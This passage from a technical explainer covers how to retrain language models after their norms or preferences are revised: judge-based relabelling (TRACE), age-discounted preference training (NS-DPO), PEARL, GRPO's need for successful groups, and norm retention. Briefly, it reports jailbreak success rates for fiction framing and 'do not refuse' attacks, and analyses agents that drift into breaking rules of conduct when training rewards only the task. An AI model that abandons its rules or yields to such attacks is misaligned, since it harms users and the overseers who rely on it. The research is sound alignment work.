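$$\ell_{\text{suppress}} = -\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

summed over the two answers. This loss teaches the chatbot to avoid both a full refund and a refund with a fee on day 20, but it doesn't teach it to refuse, so the chatbot might start offering store credit. TRACE can therefore ask a stronger model to write a compliant answer and train the chatbot to prefer that. The preprint describes experiments with such corrections, which no human checked.

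Not every conflict is equally useful for learning the new rules, so TRACE gives each one a weight. It first assembles a small batch of pairs with the right preferences under the new rules, 100 of them in the example command. From this batch it computes a gradient $g$, the direction in which the model's weights should move to follow the new rules better. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each conflict's own loss and sets

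$$w_i = \max(0,\; g \cdot g_i)$$

before scaling the weights to add up to 1. Take a model with only two adjustable numbers and $g = (1, 0)$. A conflict with gradient $(0.8, 0.1)$ gets a weight of 0.8, and one with gradient $(0.2, 0.9)$ gets 0.2. A conflict with gradient $(-0.5, 0.3)$ would move the model away from the overall goal, so it gets zero.

TRACE adapts this weighting from U2A, an earlier method that improves a model by making it unlearn selected examples. An exact calculation would also need the curvature of the loss, which is infeasible to compute for billions of parameters, so TRACE assumes the curvature is the same in every direction. The batch also includes prompts for which both old answers are wrong. For these, TRACE pairs one of the old answers with a compliant answer drawn at random from the whole dataset, usually from a different prompt. Part of the overall direction therefore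 comes from preferring compliant but off-topic answers.

For the retained pairs, TRACE adds a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{conflicts}} w_i\, \ell_i + \alpha \sum_{\text{retained}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one applies only where the judge found that the old preference still holds.

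### How well TRACE worked

The researchers tested TRACE on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main dataset was PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of preference pairs with labels for 19 kinds of harm. Under the old rules, the model had to avoid all 19. The new rules ranked the harms by priority and were looser in some respects, allowing exceptions for educational and historical material, for example. They were stricter in others, adding duties such as acknowledging uncertainty and considering different cultures.

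The simpler baseline was ordinary DPO with the same judge's labels. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge rated as complying with the new rules.

| Model | Pairs | Ordinary DPO with the judge's labels | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 35.9 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 52.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 37.1 | 54.4 |
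| Gemma-2-9B | 10,000 | 48.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20,000 | 53.9 | 71.8 |

With both models, TRACE did slightly better with 5,000 pairs than the baseline did with 20,000. But even with 20,000 pairs, more than a quarter of its answers broke the new rules.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Suppressing every pair instead of sorting them lowered Llama's agreement with the new rules from 70.7% to 58.1%. Giving all conflicts equal weight lowered it to 62.8%. Removing the penalty on retained pairs raised agreement slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1.

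Its average score fell from 81.4 to 78.2 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. A model fully retrained on new labels scored 81.3, and U2A scored 80.8. Its scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within the margin of error.

Human annotators compared answers from TRACE, U2A and the fully retrained model without knowing which was which. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of cases, and the fully retrained model to TRACE in 68.2%. The project page describes the 81.8% as the share of a gap that TRACE closed, but the table on that page and the preprint both report it as a win rate. Converting the win rates to scores with the Bradley–Terry model puts TRACE between three fifths and four fifths of the way from U2A to full retraining, depending on the comparisons used.

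The fully retrained models were also more robust to attacks. Attacks that framed harmful requests as fiction succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against the fully retrained models. Attacks that added instructions not to refuse succeeded 19.7% of the time against TRACE and 12.8% against the fully retrained models.

These comparisons don't show how TRACE would perform against human re-annotation. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used a program to change the old labels into the ones for full retraining. Annotators who understood the reasons for the new rules might have produced better labels, or their disagreements might have made the labels worse.

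### Relying on a model as judge

TRACE uses GPT-4o both to replace human annotators and to score the results. If GPT-4o misapplies the exception for educational material, it sorts the pairs wrongly, TRACE trains the new model to make the same error, and the test counts that error as success. The human comparison is more independent, but it measures only which answer people prefer, not how often the answers comply.

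Sen Sharma and colleagues address this concern by comparing TRACE with a baseline that used the same judge. The baseline did much worse, so access to GPT-4o alone doesn't explain the gains. They also flipped some of the judge's labels at random. TRACE's agreement fell from 70.2% to 67.4% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 61.5% with 20% flipped. Even the lower figure was above the 55.8% that U2A achieved with clean labels. Full retraining lost more agreement than TRACE, falling from 73.8% to 62.4%.

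A 20% error rate is plausible. Models labeled the texts in the BabelSafe benchmark by judging them against written safety rules, and the benchmark includes only texts on which at least four models agreed. Human annotators still agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average, though some of these disagreements may have been the annotators' mistakes. Random flips are also less harmful than real errors because they tend to cancel out across similar cases, whereas a judge that misunderstands a rule gets the same kind of case wrong every time.

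Judge errors matter most when the revision is narrow. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old pairs, and a revision makes the preferred answer in 500 of them break the rules. If the judge assesses each answer correctly 95% of the time, it will flag about 475 of those 500. But it will also wrongly flag about 475 of the 9,500 preferred answers that still comply, so half of the flagged answers are mistakes, and TRACE would train the model against about 475 compliant answers.

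The developer can reduce these mistakes by having people check only the apparent conflicts, which in this example means reading 950 pairs instead of 10,000. She can also have the judge apply the old rules to the same answers. If the judge finds that a preferred answer broke those rules too, the revision can't explain the conflict, which probably comes from a mistake in the judge's verdict or the original label.

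TRACE also requires the original preference data, which a company adapting somebody else's model may not have, and it assumes that the old rules are written down. If they aren't, the preprint suggests inferring them from the model's outputs with Inverse Constitutional AI, but the researchers didn't test the two methods together.

### Weighting pairs by their age

People's preferences can also change without any revision that a judge could read. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for this case, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which needs only the date of each preference.

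Ordinary preference training assumes that an answer's score never changes, so it treats old judgements that contradict new ones as noise. NS-DPO uses a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the score also depends on the time $t$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_0,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the scores for the present, but most of her data comes from the past. NS-DPO therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss $\ell_i$ by a weight that shrinks with age:

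$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \gamma^{k_i}\, \ell_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the pair's age in time steps, measured from the most recent data, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of one month, a pair from a year ago counts $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$ times as much as a new one, and a pair from three years ago counts 0.16 times as much. If the developer has collected the same number of pairs every month for many years, all the pairs together count as much as 20 months of new data.

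This discount may be too slow for a sudden change. If preferences reversed six months ago, pairs from before the reversal still account for about 74% of the total weight in such a store. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.7 reduces their share to 12%, but the whole store then counts only as much as 3.3 months of data at full weight.

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified model in which $d$ numbers describe each answer. They measure regret as the expected reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best one for present preferences. With $n$ pairs and a variation budget $B$, which here limits the total change in the best model's parameters, the regret is at most on the order of

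$$d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. When preferences are fixed, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data with fixed preferences and 16 times as much with changing ones, if $B$ stays the same. The guarantee also assumes data from every time step and a reference model that covers the relevant answers.

The theory recommends a discount factor of

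$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps. More change calls for faster forgetting, and $B = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. As in the bandit problems, the designer has to know or guess the budget.

### Testing NS-DPO on simulated drift

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with 100 time steps and 20 pairs per step. Preferences stayed constant for the first third of the steps, shifted gradually for the next third, and then stayed at their new values. The total change was about 3.1 with $d = 8$, for which the formula gives $\gamma = 0.94$. The exact value mattered little, since the trained model ranked the two answers correctly in more than 80% of test pairs for every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window that kept only the last 33 steps eventually did equally well but needed more training, and its results depended more on the window's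 length.

They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat on three sets of preferences with simulated drift. In the first, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per step, NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences depended on time, didn't help noticeably.

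The second experiment simulated a sudden change of evaluator. One reward model labelled the earlier pairs and another took over at step 51, 66 or 81. NS-DPO helped most when the change came late and reversed nearly all the labels, with an advantage of up to 20 percentage points. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. A revision that changes 5% of cases is far below this level. The two methods also performed equally well without drift, so discounting did no measurable harm there.

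In the third set, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points when the switch was gradual, and also beat it when the switch was sudden. But for this dataset the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change. For a change at step 80 of 100, their formula gives 0.77, which reduces the weight of a pair from that step to less than 1%. A developer who knows the date this precisely could instead drop the older pairs on the affected topics.

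All these experiments used simulated drift, and in the second and third the researchers assigned dates to the pairs at random. Real datasets may be harder because the topics change along with the preferences. If users asked mostly about homework two years ago and ask mostly about programming today, giving old pairs less weight also gives homework questions less weight.

### Old judgements that still hold

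NS-DPO gives old judgements less weight even when they are still right. Suppose the shop has 40 pairs about customers who bring back a recalled child seat, all from three years ago. The rule on recalls hasn't changed, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ a month these 40 pairs count only as much as about six new ones. A pair from last month that accepts a refund on day 20 is now wrong because the owner has since shortened the return period, yet it still has a weight of 0.95. Discounting does the most harm in rare cases because few recent pairs replace the old ones.

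*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this problem in a related setting. For each user, its system uses a small network to predict how highly the user would rate each of several answers, without retraining a language model. It shows one answer and learns only from that answer's rating. Like the bandit algorithms with confidence bounds, it adds a bonus for answers whose predicted ratings are uncertain. In standard versions, the estimated uncertainty shrinks with every observation, so if the user's taste changes, they keep relying on predictions that have become wrong.

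PEARL makes the system uncertain again, but only about the features involved in a surprising error. It stores its uncertainty in a matrix $A^{-1}$ and describes each answer by a list of features $g$. When a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error, it makes the update

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\, (r - \hat{r})^2\, g g^{\top}$$

where $r$ is the actual rating, $\hat{r}$ the predicted one and $\eta$ a constant. Suppose the only features are length and formality, and the system has an uncertainty of 0.1 about each, stored as 0.01. A user who used to like long answers gives one a rating 0.5 below the prediction. With $\eta = 1$ and an answer that differs only in length, the stored value for length rises to 0.26, an uncertainty of about 0.51. The value for formality stays at 0.01, so the system goes back to testing answers of different lengths without relearning how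 formal they should be.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on 1,500 users' ratings of answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in some users' preferences. It did 3 to 10 percentage points better than sliding windows and discounting, which forget everything at the same rate. Under moderate drift, it also did 4.0 points better than a system that always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating, and it matched that system when preferences were stable. But PEARL depends on new ratings, so it can't identify which pairs in an old dataset are still valid.

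*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also gives older data less weight in preference training, but only within a single conversation, not across datasets collected over years. Its method, DZ-TiDPO, helps a model follow a user who changes her mind halfway through.

A developer could apply PEARL's idea to stored pairs by collecting a small recent sample and checking how well a model trained on the old pairs predicts it, topic by topic. Suppose the model predicts 85% of recent judgements about complaints but only 50% of those about returns. The developer should then discount or relabel the old pairs about returns and keep full weight on those about complaints. With 200 recent pairs per topic, the standard error of each percentage is about 2.5 to 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of this size. No published experiment has tested this procedure on preference data for language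 models.

### Relabelling, discounting or new annotation

Relabelling is usually the best choice when the revision is written down and a judge can apply it reliably. It can keep old pairs that still fit the revised rules and correct recent ones that don't. Before relabelling the whole store, the developer should have people label a few hundred pairs and compare their labels with the judge's, counting missed conflicts and false reports separately. If the revision is narrow, people should also check the conflicts the judge reports, because false ones can easily outnumber real ones.

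Discounting older examples suits gradual changes in taste, such as a growing preference for short answers, where a judge has no written rule to apply. It requires little extra computation because it only adds a weight to the training loss. It works poorly for rules that rarely come up and for stable rules whose examples are mostly old. The developer can combine relabelling and discounting by relabelling the pairs that the written rules cover, giving them full weight, and discounting only the pairs that depend on taste.

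Neither method can supply good answers that the stored data doesn't contain. If a revision allows the chatbot to discuss a topic it used to refuse, the old pairs may contain only refusals and bad answers, in which case the developer needs new answers from people or a stronger model. She also needs new human labels when the judge keeps misapplying the revised rule or when annotators disagree about what it means. If annotators disagree, the rule may also need clearer wording. Even when relabelling works well, she should keep a few hundred new human labels out of training and use them for testing, because testing on labels from the judge that sorted the training data would hide that judge's mistakes.

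## How fast retraining changes the behaviour

Once an evaluator applies the revised norms, a developer can retrain the model by reinforcement learning. How long this takes depends heavily on how often the model already gives the new answer. The evaluator rewards the good answers among the model's own attempts, so it can't reward an answer the model never gives.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters. They built a world of small puzzles in which they controlled everything a model had learned beforehand and could calculate what an ideal agent would do.

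### A key that stops working

In each puzzle, obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, comes with a key and a hammer. The key is usually the right tool and works 80% of the time. In a share $\nu$ of cases, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed attempt produces the message "nothing" either way, so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

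An ideal agent uses Bayes' rule. After $k$ failures of the key, its belief that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, this belief is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44. The agent should therefore switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

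The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. After $k$ failures, this player picked the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ instead of always taking the better bet. The models copied this hedging almost exactly. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer.

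| How often the lock changes | Failures of the key | Ideal belief | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of cases | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of cases | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The training moved the models towards the better bet, whether that was the key or the hammer, even though the key earns most of the rewards and so might have become entrenched. Mixing the two earns less reward than always taking the better one. After two failures at $\nu = 0.05$, always taking the hammer on the last attempt wins 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the models' original mixture and 35% for always taking the key. On new puzzles, the training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

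### Runs that learn everything or nothing

All these models had been trained on enough examples of the hammer being used at the right moment to try it themselves. In the next experiment, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made such examples rare by mixing in games by a player who stayed with the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. Of the decisions made after two failures in the scripted games, the share that switched to the hammer then ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

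At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch, but all 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer failed. In these 90 runs, reinforcement learning reduced the small probability that the model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the agent usually learned to switch tools for all of them or none. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with the agent switching for none of the rules, 53 for all nine and only 19 for some. In one successful run, the agent never tried the other tool on one of the rules, yet its switch rate for that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure.

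Such a habit helps when it fits every rule, as it did here. After a real revision, it could spread to unchanged cases. A chatbot that learns to refuse late returns of shoes might also start refusing late returns of recalled child seats, which the shop still accepts. The experiment included no exempt rule, so it doesn't show how far the habit would spread.

### Counting the groups that succeed

Some runs fail because of how the training method works. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25.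 The model then becomes more likely to repeat the successful attempt. If all four fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A run therefore learns a new action from groups in which at least one attempt takes that action and wins. With $G$ groups of $N$ attempts, and a probability $p$ that a single attempt does this, the expected number of successful groups is

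$$G\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

The developer can calculate the expected number of successful groups before training, using the original model's value of $p$. Across 400 runs, a run had an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35. About one run in ten learned when it was 10, and about nine in ten did when it was 80.

Suppose $p = 0.01$. A group of 4 then contains a success about 3.9% of the time, so reaching even odds takes about 890 groups, or 3,600 attempts. A group of 256 contains a success 92% of the time, so 38 groups are enough, but they use 9,700 attempts. Large groups waste attempts here because a second success in the same group adds little. The waste nearly disappears when successes are very rare. At $p = 0.0001$, both group sizes need about 350,000 attempts.

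The probability $p$ also varies between problems, so the researchers added up the chances for each problem. Problems with an unchanged lock add nothing to the total. One set of ten runs used groups of 256 on 400 problems. Only about 20 of those problems would have had a changed lock, so the runs couldn't reach 35 successful groups, and only one run learned to switch. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch, though this also meant eight times as many attempts.

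The count also predicted how much a larger budget would help in settings where runs had failed. With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers gave 20 new runs four or eight times the original budget. The formula predicted that 15.1 of them would learn to switch, and 15 did. If the switch were ten times rarer, the formula predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning to switch.

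The threshold of 35 successful groups comes from models with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and it changes with the training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many groups. A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, required about one and a half times as many. In all 13 recipes the researchers tried, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But their fit couldn't predict the threshold for recipes outside the tested range, and GRPO was the only training method they tested. They also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, but it gave invalid commands too often to be trained on whole games.

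### Why permissions may take longer than prohibitions

The reward in the puzzle world never changed, so the study didn't test a revision. Its count still suggests, though this isn't one of the study's findings, that a model will usually learn a new prohibition faster than a new permission.

A new prohibition applies to something the agent still does. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples shortens its return period to 14 days, and its chatbot still accepts 98% of returns on day 20. The evaluator marks those acceptances as wrong, and the 2% of refusals give the model correct attempts to learn from. If the puzzle world's threshold applied, training with groups of 8 attempts would reach even odds after about 235 groups.

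A new permission allows behaviour that the agent has almost stopped trying. If the chatbot has learned to avoid a topic and discusses it in only 1 of 10,000 attempts, the same calculation gives about 44,000 groups.

The asymmetry depends on the details of the revision. If the chatbot accepted every return on day 20, all attempts in each group would fail and the chatbot would learn nothing from GRPO, even though the norm is a prohibition. A training method that compares rewards with a fixed standard could still push it away from the forbidden answer. A norm that only permits the chatbot to discuss the topic causes the same problem here as in relabelling, because refusals still comply. The developer has to reward the new behaviour more highly than refusal to make it more common.

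Research on bandit problems supports the same asymmetry. Algorithms that detect changes usually rely on forced exploration, which means regularly trying inferior actions. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) points out that an algorithm for rewards that never rise works without forced exploration, because an action the agent has abandoned can't become better than it was.

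Psychologists call a related pattern the hot stove effect. A diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and never corrects the impression. A lucky meal at a bad restaurant misleads the diner only until a return visit. According to *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), the bias arises even if a bad experience only makes people visit less often.

### Giving the new behaviour a chance to succeed

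The most direct remedy is to use more groups, and the puzzle study provides controlled evidence for this. Dividing a fixed number of attempts into smaller groups usually gives more successful groups. Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 4 and the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs learned to switch when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each problem appeared 32 or 64 times.

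A run that seems stuck is also worth continuing. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split a fixed budget into two, four or eight fresh starts from the original model, the number of successes fell from 9 of 10 to 7, 5 and 3 respectively. Each fresh start discarded the previous one's progress towards its first successes. When they continued failed runs instead, 21 of 30 learned the switch.

The developer can also choose problems from the changed cases, since only those can produce a success with the new behaviour. But she should include unchanged cases too. If every chest in the puzzle world had a changed lock, the best strategy would be to take the hammer immediately, because trying the key would never help.

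A bandit learner in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) directed its exploration in a similar way, using its forced trials mainly on actions that showed signs of having changed instead of trying each in turn. Over 50,000 rounds, this cut the average detection delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 and raised the average number of changes detected from 5.1 to 6.3, out of 9.3. However, *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) finds that a learner doesn't need forced trials if it already tries inferior actions often enough.

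If the new behaviour almost never appears, the developer can supply examples of it. *MAG* (2026) describes an agent that carries out tasks on websites and receives a reward only if it completes them. Ten attempts to train it with ordinary GRPO, using various rewards and task orders, produced no lasting improvement because the agent never succeeded on most tasks. The researchers solved this by adding up to two recorded expert demonstrations to a group of attempts, so that a group of failures also contains a success. The ten failed training attempts are good evidence that such an agent lacks a first success to learn from, but they don't show how many demonstrations a revised norm would need.

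Prompts can also help the model produce its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that any guidance which raises the success rate above zero makes mixed groups, those with both successes and failures, possible. *XRPO* (2025) puts worked examples in the prompt for problems on which every attempt fails. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a smaller model writes the beginning of each solution and the model being trained continues from there. This produced more mixed groups but lowered the average reward, because some beginnings were misleading.

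These studies concern problems too hard for the model. A revised norm usually requires something that the model can do but has learned to avoid, so putting the new rule in the prompt during training may be enough. Suppose this raises compliance from 0.2% to 12%, as in the earlier example of a strong contrary habit. With groups of 8, the number of groups needed for even odds would fall from about 2,200 to about 55. The model might then learn to comply only when the rule is in its prompt, so the developer should also train it on the successful answers with the rule removed.

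### Depth of experience and length of memory

How firmly an agent holds on to a norm also depends on how much experience supports it and how much of that experience the agent retains. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analysed this for an agent that sometimes must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. They call it socialization when the agent learns this choice from what people reward. They then asked how long what it learned lasts if later training rewards only completing tasks.

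Their agent keeps a count for each kind of situation. Suppose people have rewarded obedience in one kind of situation $n_H$ times and have never rewarded breaking the rule there. The agent then meets the same situation $n$ times in training that rewards only the task. If it starts with no preference, the probability that it breaks the rule is

$$f = \frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}$$

This reaches one half when $n = n_H$, so the agent needs as many contrary lessons as it had lessons in obedience. The same is true of the learner that averages all its past rewards.

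An agent that forgets, like the earlier learner with a step size of 0.1, reverses its behaviour after at most 7 contrary lessons, no matter how many lessons in obedience came before. The table shows both kinds of agent. Its last column gives the point by which an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter has probably seen a violation.

| Memory | Lessons in obedience | Contrary lessons until reversal | Contrary lessons until a violation is likely |
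|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets a tenth each time | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets a tenth each time | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Violations appear long before reversal because many small risks add up. At the $j$-th contrary lesson, the probability of a violation is roughly $j/n_H$. Over $n$ lessons these probabilities add up to about $n^2/(2n_H)$, and the chance of seeing no violation is about

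$$e^{-n^2/(2n_H)}$$

This falls to one half at $n \approx 1.18\sqrt{n_H}$. Giving the agent 100 times as many lessons in obedience therefore delays reversal by a factor of 100, but the first violation by a factor of only about 10. After 1,000 lessons in obedience and 37 contrary ones, the evaluator has probably seen a violation, even though the agent still obeys 96% of the time. If the evaluator checks 100 copies of the agent running at once, a violation becomes likely after only 4 contrary lessons.

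This result depends on the agent matching its behaviour to its record, breaking the rule 4% of the time when 4% of its evidence favours doing so. Brennan and colleagues derive this matching from a model of evolution in which a copy of the agent survives only if it takes the rewarded action. A lineage whose copies all acted the same way would die out the first time that action went unrewarded. If some copies that obey survive even when obedience goes unrewarded, the best agent may obey completely until the contrary evidence passes a threshold. In one version of their model, with a threshold of one half, an agent with 1,000 lessons favouring obedience would not break the rule during the first 1,000 contrary lessons.

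Brennan and colleagues consider a designer who builds in a strong initial preference for obedience, worth 10,000 observations. After 100 real lessons, reversing the agent's behaviour takes about 10,100 contrary lessons, instead of the 100 it would take without that preference. This protection also hinders good revisions, because the agent needs the same amount of evidence to give up a rule that people later decide was wrong.

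### What small networks retained

Brennan and colleagues also tested whether neural networks behave like the counting agent. Their networks had two layers of 32 units and learned to act in 144 situations. In 60 of these, people never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks first trained for 20,000 steps (about 139 per situation) with human rewards, then for 3,000 steps (about 21 per situation) with rewards only for the task.

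Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Others learned from rewards for their own actions, using a basic form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The researchers also varied the networks' memory through replay, which mixes stored experience into later training. Networks with full replay trained on samples from their whole history, while those without replay trained only on the newest observation. The table shows how often each learner broke the rule in the 60 situations after the rewards changed.

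| Learner | Experience used | Contrary lessons per situation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | Whole history | 21 | 13% |
| Prediction network | Whole history | 21 | 12% |
| Prediction network | Newest only | 3.5 | Over 97% |
| REINFORCE network | Newest only | 10 | 100% |
| REINFORCE network | Whole history | 21 | 0% |

Replay made a far larger difference than the training method. The REINFORCE network with full replay probably kept following the rule because its history still contained far more rewards for obeying it, and because the network had stopped taking the other action and so had little chance to be rewarded for that action.

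The researchers then reversed the order, which is closer to the situation of a developer correcting a bad habit. After 2,000 steps that rewarded only the task, the networks received 20,000 steps of human rewards. The prediction network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time at the end. Without replay, violations fell below 10% within about 30 steps. Most of the 144 situations hadn't come up by then, so the network must have applied what it learned in a few situations to the rest.

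This suggests replaying old data selectively during a revision, because replaying unchanged cases protects behaviour that should stay, while replaying changed cases with their old labels reinforces the outdated norm. The networks were tiny and their situations consisted of two numbers, so we don't yet know how closely language models follow the same pattern. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. A model that has adapted can rebound to its earlier behaviour when training continues, which is a separate problem from slow adaptation.

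### When earlier learning speeds up the next change

In the counting agent, more experience with a norm always makes it slower to change. Several experiments contradict this as a general rule.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) simulated a crossroads without traffic lights, where cars learned from collisions and delays which ones should stop. At first, 30% more traffic ran north–south than east–west, and after about 25,000 time steps the cars had settled on a norm that east–west traffic stops. At step 44,000 the researchers reversed the traffic pattern. The opposite norm was in place by about step 50,000, so adapting took roughly 6,000 steps, about a quarter of the original time.

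Mashayekhi and colleagues attribute the difference to the cars' existing notion of norms, but other features of the simulation may explain part of it. The cars moved their estimates a fifth of the way towards each new reward, so old evidence faded too quickly to slow them down. They also explored at random much more at the start than later, which would have prolonged the first phase. The penalty for stopping grew with the waiting time, so the old norm probably brought larger penalties as soon as more cars had to wait. The researchers didn't compare these cars with ones that met the new traffic pattern without earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of earlier learning.

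In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game in which the model makes two presses, choosing between two buttons each time. One copy in each pair usually received a reward when it pressed B and then A. The other, called the yoked copy, received the same rewards in the same order whatever it pressed. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness, in which only one dog in each pair could end an electric shock. Afterwards, both copies learned a new version of the game with different buttons.

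The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. Schulz measured each copy's average improvement over its own starting point during 32 training updates, and the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more reward than their yoked partners. The advantage was 3.02 points in a repetition with eight separately trained starting models, and 3.90 points with a model about three times as large. Both groups reached nearly the same final performance after 16 updates.

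A comparison with copies that had received no rewards showed that having control helped, rather than that lacking it did harm. The unrewarded copies learned about as fast as the yoked copies, while copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the unrewarded ones. Much of this advantage came from practice. Copies with control had pressed B and then A in almost every game, and other copies that Schulz trained on the same button presses without the rewards gained 3.35 points.

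He therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical button presses, fixed in advance, and received the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed the same sequence, and for the other they came at random. The first copy later learned a new, three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 percentage points. Since the presses were identical, differences in practice can't explain this result.

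The test most relevant to revisions required A and then B, the opposite of the rule rewarded earlier. In the first eight pairs, the copies with control had an advantage of at least 3.27 points. Across the eight separately trained starting models, the advantage was only 0.61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.82, so there may have been none. The result is also harder to interpret because every copy had kept practising A and then B in a second game and already produced it often. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training can speed up learning in general, but gives only weak evidence that it speeds up the reversal of a rule.

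The puzzle world provides another counterexample. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the number of original training games that included a rule from 900 to 90,000. Models that had rarely seen the rule responded less to each failure of the key. More experience with a rule that sometimes changes had taught the other models when to stop relying on it. The counting agent couldn't learn this, because it records only how often each action was rewarded, not how often the norm changes.

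People can also be less responsive to losses after early success. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), participants switched strategy on 35% of trials after one loss and 51% after two, but the increase was smaller among those who had unusually high early success. An agent whose norms have never failed during training may likewise be slow to give them up.

A developer therefore can't use the amount of earlier training or a model's current answers to judge how much retraining the model needs. In two of Schulz's four tests, the copies with control started behind their partners and still learned faster. He recommends estimating the speed of learning directly, for example with a short trial run. If the trial shows no progress, the developer should estimate how many successful groups it contained before concluding that the model won't adapt.

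## Three kinds of forgetting after a revision

A model can pass its tests after retraining and still have a problem that appears only later or in other cases. Suppose the shop retrains its chatbot for the 14-day return period, and the chatbot now refuses ordinary returns on day 20. Three things may still be wrong:

- Two months later, the shop trains the chatbot on product descriptions, and it starts accepting returns on day 20 again. The old norm had left a residue in its weights.
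- The chatbot also refuses a recalled child seat on day 20, although the shop still takes those back. Retraining has destroyed a norm that should have stayed, which is catastrophic forgetting.
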